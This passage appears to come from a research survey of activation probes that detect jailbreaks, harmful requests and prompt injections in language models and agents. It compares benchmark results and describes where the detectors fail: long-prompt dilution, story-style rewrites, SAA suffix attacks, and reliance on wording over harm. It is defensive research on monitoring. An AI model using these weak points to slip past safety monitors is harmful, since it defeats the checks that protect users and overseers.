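Mean pooling can fail because a prompt is long. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1 and the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 5. In a prompt of 100 tokens the mean is 2, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the detector flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

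Kramár and colleagues found both problems in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, without long prompts or jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of attacks missed and, in the last column, the percentage of long harmless prompts flagged.

| Probe | Short attacks | Known jailbreaks | Multi-turn attacks | Long attacks | Long harmless prompts flagged |
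|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 70.5 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 2.4 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Attention within a rolling window | 8.6 | 2.4 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 3.3 | 29.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Attention within a window of ten tokens solved most of the problem with long prompts without long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Neither method much improved detection of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included some.

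The choice of pooling also affected how well the probes transferred to jailbreaks. The attention probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than undisguised attacks, so the disguises seem to have made the requests easier to detect. But it missed 43% of a separate set of requests that another model had rewritten as parts of stories.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe can combine activations from several layers, and training averages the probe's scores over a sliding window so that one odd token doesn't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700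 hours, hired testers found no jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. This is a demanding test because the testers could invent new attacks, but it measures the whole system, not how well the probe alone transfers to unseen attacks.

### Holding out whole data sets

Researchers usually train a probe on part of each data set and test it on the rest. Fomin compared this with holding out one whole data set for testing at a time. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 data sets, two of which Fomin merged for this test. They included jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary text, and 47% were malicious.

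The AUROC of a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on data sets left out of training. It fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two smaller Qwen models. Each figure for left-out data pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, so differences in scale between the probes' scores may explain part of the drop.

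The averages cover results that differ widely between data sets. The next table shows the Llama probe's results on some of the unseen data sets, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Data set left out | Contents | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the results of tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
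| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 17.4% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0.4% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the probe caught more than twice as large a share of one as of the other, so the type of attack is not enough to predict transfer. Transfer also depends on the model. The Llama probe caught almost all of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

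Some data sets had their own test split, so accuracy on that split can be compared with accuracy when the data set is left out of training. When Fomin left out a mixed set of injections and harmless prompts, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. For another mixed set, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

### New jailbreak families at a low false positive rate

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how many jailbreaks a probe catches when false alarms have to be rare. They trained a linear probe on 800 harmless prompts and 800 malicious ones from collections of harmful requests, then tested it on twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set the threshold on real user prompts and measured false alarms on other prompts from the same source. The protected models were small chat models from 2023 and 2024.

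| Model | Average AUROC | Caught at 5% FPR | Caught at 1% FPR | SAA caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% | 46.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% | 0.0% |

SAA is a family of attacks that puts a request into a fixed template and adds an optimised string of characters. The probe missed it on Llama-2 and Llama-3 for different reasons. On Llama-2 its AUROC for SAA was 0.882, so most SAA prompts scored above most harmless ones, but not above the few highest-scoring harmless prompts that determine the threshold. On Llama-3 the AUROC was 0.586, so the probe ranked SAA prompts above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance. A much simpler check for improbable runs of text caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at an FPR of 1%.

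The threshold also depends on which harmless prompts the designer uses to set it. When Tehabsim and colleagues set it for an FPR of 5% on Dolly's tidy instructions, the linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of real user prompts. Dolly was also part of the probe's training data, which helps explain why its prompts scored so low.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether adding examples of a missed attack helps a detector catch it. They used another detector, MTK, which checks at each layer how an input's nearest harmless and malicious reference prompts are ordered by distance. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of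 the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same references with ordinary harmful requests affected the other families much less, so the SAA examples caused most of the decline.

### Do probes learn the wording instead of the harm?

One explanation for these failures is that probes respond to how malicious prompts are written rather than what they ask for. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for this. Each of its classifiers was trained on the last token's activations for harmless prompts from Alpaca and malicious prompts from one other data set. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained with BeaverTailsEval as the malicious set was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from the same two sources. But it caught only 29.0% of HarmBench and 41.7% of AdvBench, and it flagged 14.0% of Dolly's harmless instructions. A classifier trained with ForbiddenQuestions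 instead caught 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues ran four controls to find out what the classifiers had learned:

- **Word counts.** A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, without using the language model, was between 84% and 100% accurate when tested on its training sources.
- **Harmless substitutes.** They had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts and keep the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama classifier trained on Alpaca and AdvBench still flagged 79% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts.
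- **Paraphrases.** When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, the same classifier flagged only 4%.
- **Trigger words.** The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

The substitutes and the trigger words are good evidence that these classifiers responded to form and vocabulary. The word counts are weaker evidence, because two classifiers can both succeed on the training sources for different reasons. The paraphrase test didn't reword harmful prompts in the same way, so the classifier might treat anything in GPT-4o's phrasing as harmless.

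The classifiers could also fit the training data without learning about harm. If every malicious example comes from one source and every harmless example from another, the style of the source predicts the label perfectly. The same language models labelled at least 96% of HarmBench and AdvBench correctly when Wang and colleagues prompted them directly, so the information about harm was available.

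A probe's reliance on style or topic may also depend on its layer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses two harmless collections of text as a control, since a detector of harm should not be able to tell them apart. A probe on an early layer separated the two collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.933 on harmful versus harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found severe drops in performance at the first, middle and last layers, but their training data would have rewarded a shortcut at any layer.

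Results on Fomin's larger collection were more mixed. A classifier could identify a prompt's data set from the last layer's activations 89% of the time, so probes could have used this information as a shortcut. If they did, removing it should help them transfer. But when Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the data set, average accuracy on left-out data fell by 1.75 percentage points. Detection of the LLMail injections rose by 21.4 points, while detection of InjecAgent fell by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

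The directions that identify a data set therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate an attack. Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching off 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by 0.1 points. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the whole drop. None of seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and using training to discourage recognition of the data set, raised the average result by more than 0.7 points.

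### The same conversation without the injection

Kale and Vishwanath found a shortcut that even testing on new applications would not reveal. They studied AI agents in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, chat and travel applications. The standard method trains a probe only on attacked runs, using the moments just after the agent has read an injection as positive examples and all other moments as negative examples.

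A probe can therefore separate the two groups by timing and the amount of new text, without detecting the injection itself. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen in training. Its AUROC was still 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications, because injections arrived at predictable moments there too.

Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to remove the shortcut. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that a detector could not infer the label from formatting alone. The table gives medians, in percent, over six recent open-weight models. The last row uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and the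 other rows use the default threshold of 0.5.

| Share flagged | Seen applications, standard probe | Seen, new training data | New applications, standard probe | New, new training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attacks without special formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
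| Attacks that fooled the agent | 79 | 95 | 80 | 82 |

Most of the fall in false alarms came from the new examples. With the standard data, a different fitting method still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications. But that method explains most of the rise from 79% to 95% in the last row, since it reached 91% without the new examples.

The repair also depended partly on the formatting of the added examples. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in seen applications. If an operator sets the threshold on a new application's own traffic, the standard probe catches 87% of the attacks that fool the agent, while the improved probe catches 74%. That threshold is so strict that most clean twins score below it, which hides the shortcut.

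### Where probes transfer well

McKenzie and colleagues report the clearest success, on a different task. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious harm. To create the training examples, GPT-4o invented varied situations and then wrote prompts for each in different languages, lengths, tones and styles. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

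The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six outside data sets, including medical notes, tool use and posts about mental health. Within the synthetic data, training on one language, length, tone or style and testing on another had no significant effect on accuracy.

Unlike in Wang and colleagues' training set, both classes came from the same process and varied in the same ways, so the label had little to do with style. The task was also easier in some respects, because nobody had written the test prompts to get past a detector and the researchers had also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. Even so, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. Hand-written examples showed that vocabulary still affected the probe. In one, the word "emergency" made it flag a question about collecting a food delivery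 through an emergency exit. Adding just 32 examples from the target data sets improved the results considerably.

More varied training data can also help detectors catch malicious prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers of Wang and colleagues caught at most 42% of AdvBench after training on one malicious source, while Fomin's probe caught 91% after training on every data set except AdvBench. The difference was smaller on HarmBench, where the classifiers caught at most 29% and the probe caught 43%. The two set-ups also differ in ways other than their training data.

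Changing the prompt can help without new training data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, follow the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the model's answer to the user stays the same. They left out one data set at a time and ranked its malicious prompts against a shared pool of harmless ones. The table gives averages over nine data sets.

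| Model | AUROC, without | AUROC, with | Caught at 1% FPR, without | Caught at 1% FPR, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |

Telling the Llama model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised the AUROC almost as much as using named categories, so classifying seems to matter more for ranking than the names do. But with the meaningless labels, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 8 percentage points, so AUROC alone would again mislead a designer.

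David and Fomin found a possible reason for the improvement on Gemma. For each source of attacks, they computed the direction from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one. Without an added instruction, the directions for different sources were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. With the instruction, the average cosine was 0.90, so a direction learned from some attacks applied to the others. On Llama and Qwen, the directions transferred well without the instruction, so this can't explain the gain on Llama.

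### Models that also read images

Attackers can jailbreak vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by hiding a request in a picture or perturbing its pixels. *HiddenDetect* (2025) presents a detector that needs no training and measures how strongly the last token's activations point towards a refusal. On LLaVA, which is built on the text model Vicuna, harmful and harmless inputs were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24.

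Tehabsim and colleagues adapted HiddenDetect, which needs no training examples, to text-only models. Its average AUROC over their jailbreak families was 0.930 on Vicuna and 0.893 on Llama-2, but 0.626 on Mistral and 0.591 on Llama-3. They used layers 16 to 29 on every model, which may suit Vicuna better than the others.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on each of five attacks on LLaVA, three that manipulate the prompt and two that perturb the input. A rival detector based on gradients averaged 0.730 over the five, but it scored 1.000 on one attack and 0.056 on another, where it ranked nearly all the attacks below harmless inputs.

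### What carries over from image classifiers

As with images, detectors for text transfer unevenly to unseen attacks. A detector can be almost perfect on one unseen attack and useless on another, and the result changes with the layer and the protected model. Here too, a detector can fail because its threshold is wrong or because its scores rank the inputs badly. Unlike the image studies, the MTK experiment changed only the reference examples, so it showed directly that covering one attack can make a detector more vulnerable to others.

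Data set quirks matter much more for text detectors than for image detectors. An image detector usually trains on clean images and attacked copies of the same images, so the subject and style of a picture can't reveal its label. Prompt data sets rarely have such pairs, and malicious and harmless prompts often come from different sources, so subject and style can reveal the label. The clean twins of Kale and Vishwanath give text probes the kind of paired examples that most image detectors already use.

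The findings about perturbation size have no close counterpart in text. A longer prompt can dilute the signal, much as a smaller perturbation weakens it, but better pooling can recover most of the lost signal. Tramèr's link between detection and robust classification also does not carry over directly, because it assumes that inputs close together have the same correct label. In text, changing a single word, such as "bomb" to "bread", can reverse the label.

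Image studies also tend to count only attacks that fool the classifier, while most tests of text probes count every malicious prompt, whether or not it works. This can make a text probe look worse than it is. For four of the six models that Kale and Vishwanath tested in new applications, the attacks their probe missed succeeded against the agent far less often than the attacks it caught.
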